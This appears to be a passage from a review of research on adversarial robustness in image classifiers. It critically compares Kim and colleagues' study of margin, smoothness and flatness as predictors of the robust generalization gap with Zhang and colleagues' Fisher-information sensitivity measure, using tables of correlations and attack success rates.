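- the training method (standard, ordinary adversarial training, TRADES or MART)
- the number of attack steps in training (1 or 10)
- the optimizer (with or without adversarial changes to the weights)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- data augmentation (on or off)
- extra training data (with or without)
- early stopping (with or without)

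They computed every measure on the full training set and used 10-step PGD to compute the gap. For 30 published networks, they also computed the gap with AutoAttack, and it closely matched the PGD gap for all but two networks.

They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is based on how often the network with the higher value of the measure in a pair also has the larger gap. If this is true of every pair, τ is 1, and if it is false of every pair, τ is −1. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.79 means that the measure and the gap rank about 90% of pairs in the same order.

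A single τ for all the networks can hide a trend that exists only under certain conditions, so Kim and colleagues also calculated two variants. For the first, they put networks that differ in only one of the eight settings into small groups, calculated τ within each group and averaged the results. These averages had very large standard deviations, partly because a group that differs only in the number of attack steps contains two networks, so its τ can only be 1 or −1. For the second, they fixed one setting and calculated τ across all the networks that share it.

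The second variant explained one conflicting result. Boundary thickness, a version of the margin that measures the distance over which a prediction changes from one class to another, had almost no overall correlation with the gap (−0.02). It did correlate with the gap among networks from ordinary adversarial training, and the study that proposed boundary thickness had compared only networks of that kind.

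### Larger margins, smoother outputs and larger gaps

In Kim and colleagues' study, networks with larger margins and smoother outputs on the training images had larger gaps. The correlation (τ) between margin and gap was +0.79. They summarise their main result as a negative correlation of margin and smoothness with the gap, which is easy to misread. The negative values belong to measures that are low when the margin is large or the output is smooth, such as the loss on attacked training images (−0.78).

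Signs in the table are reversed where necessary so a positive value always means the gap or the accuracy increases with the property on the left. The middle column covers only networks with a mean loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, which excludes networks with little or no robustness.

| Property, measured on training images | τ with gap, all networks | τ with gap, robust networks | τ with robust test accuracy, all networks |
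|---|---|---|---|
| Lower loss under attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Larger probability margin under attack | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Smoother: predictions differ less between clean and attacked images | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Smoother: output changes less per unit of input change | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.40 |
| Flatter, by the average-case measure of Stutz and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Flatter, by the rise in clean loss after one worst-case change to the weights | 0.07 | 0.26 | −0.18 |
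| Smaller gradient of the loss with respect to the input | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

Most of these properties correlate with higher robust accuracy on test images and also with a larger gap between training and test robust accuracy. A standard network fails on nearly all attacked images in both sets, so its gap is close to zero. Adversarial training can raise robust accuracy to 100% on the training images, but no network in the study got above 65% on the test images. Robust accuracy and the gap therefore grow together, and any property that distinguishes robust networks from standard ones will correlate with both.

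The margin also correlates with the gap partly because of how the gap is defined. A large margin on attacked training images means few errors on those images, and training error is one of the two terms in the gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that enlarging the margin beyond a certain point harms generalization. Their better evidence for this is that test robustness was highest for networks with a training loss under attack between 0.5 and 1.0, not for those with the lowest loss. But these are correlations, and overfitting could cause both the large margins and the lower test robustness.

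Linear formulas predicted the gap much better than robustness itself. Kim and colleagues combined the loss on attacked training images with one other measure at a time. Every formula for the gap accounted for 86% to 91% of the variation. The best formula for robust test accuracy accounted for 48%, and 19 of the 24 accounted for less than 25%.

They also checked the measures on more than 100 networks from RobustBench for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The loss, the probability margin and the size of the input gradient still correlated clearly with the gap on all three datasets. The input gradient was also the best indicator among networks with similar losses on attacked training images, with a τ of 0.35 in the direction used in the table.

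### Two findings about flatness

Kim and colleagues report that flatness predicts robust generalization poorly, which seems to contradict Stutz and colleagues. Much of the conflict arises because the two groups predict different quantities. Stutz and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss on test images, while Kim and colleagues mainly analyze the robust generalization gap. When Kim and colleagues used robust test accuracy instead, they also found that flatter networks were more robust, with a τ of 0.42.

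The studies do disagree about the gap itself. Stutz and colleagues found smaller gaps in flatter networks, while Kim and colleagues found larger ones. Networks with standard training probably explain part of this. Stutz and colleagues studied only adversarially trained networks, whereas Kim and colleagues' total of 1,344 is consistent with 192 having had standard training. Restricting the comparison to robust networks lowers τ from 0.36 to 0.15, which leaves little relationship. The choice of images may also matter, since one study measured flatness mainly on test images and the other on training images.

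Early stopping also changes the result. Among robust networks trained without it, those with a flatter clean loss had larger gaps, but with early stopping this correlation was close to zero. Neither study therefore gives much support for using flatness to choose between two well-trained networks.

### Fisher information as a measure of sensitivity

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, propose a measure of sensitivity that needs no attack. For an input x, the Fisher information matrix is

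F(x) = Σₖ p(k) · ∇ₓ ln p(k) · [∇ₓ ln p(k)]ᵀ

where ∇ₓ ln p(k) is the gradient of the log probability of class k with respect to the input. For a small perturbation δ, the matrix gives the approximate change in the network's probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F(x) δ

The largest eigenvalue of F(x), λ, corresponds to the direction in which the probabilities change fastest. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r in that direction changes them by about ½λr². The main score is the average λ over the test inputs, so a lower score means a less sensitive network.

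With two classes, λ equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the gradient of the difference between the logits. If the confidence p is 0.99 and this gradient has a length of 2, λ is 0.040. Doubling the logits doubles the gradient but raises the confidence to 0.9999, and λ falls to 0.0016. By this measure the network is now about 24 times less sensitive, although its decisions are the same for every input. High confidence, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of a stable region, can also come from the scale of the logits.

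They tested the measure by comparing a standard ResNet-18 with one trained adversarially on the Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack, using 500 inputs:

| Measure | Standard network | Trained on C&W | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average largest eigenvalue | 2.38 | 0.82 | 66% |
| Success rate of C&W | 93.64% | 29.60% | 68% |
| Success rate of PGD | about 99% (calculated from the reduction) | 86.67% | 13% |

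Zhang and colleagues emphasise that the eigenvalue and the C&W success rate fell by similar percentages. This similarity means little, because it depends on reporting the eigenvalue rather than its square root. The square root would rank inputs in the same order but would fall by only about 41%.

The PGD result is more important for judging whether the second network is robust, because that network had trained on a different attack. Zhang and colleagues set the result aside for the same reason. The network still fails on most images attacked with PGD, so the large drop in the eigenvalue didn't come with much robustness.

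Comparing only two networks gives very weak evidence that a measure predicts robustness, because an unrelated measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. Adversarial training also changes many other properties, including clean accuracy and confidence on clean images, and each of those might have distinguished the two networks just as well.

Zhang and colleagues also compare four architectures on CIFAR-10. Of the six pairs of networks, the average eigenvalue λ orders five pairs the same way as C&W and four pairs the same way as PGD. The average of 1/λ ranks all four networks as C&W does, but it can depend on a few inputs with eigenvalues close to zero. For the VGG16 network, the average of λ is 0.09, while the average of 1/λ is 97,686.

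The measure was worse at predicting robustness across datasets. ResNet-18 networks had an average eigenvalue of 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet. A lower eigenvalue should indicate a more robust network, but the C&W attack succeeded on 95.24% of the ImageNet inputs and only 37.08% of the medical ones.

Zhang and colleagues present the measure as a way to diagnose why a network is vulnerable, not as a replacement for attack-based tests such as AutoAttack. In their timing test on a ResNet-18, it took about three times as long as PGD.
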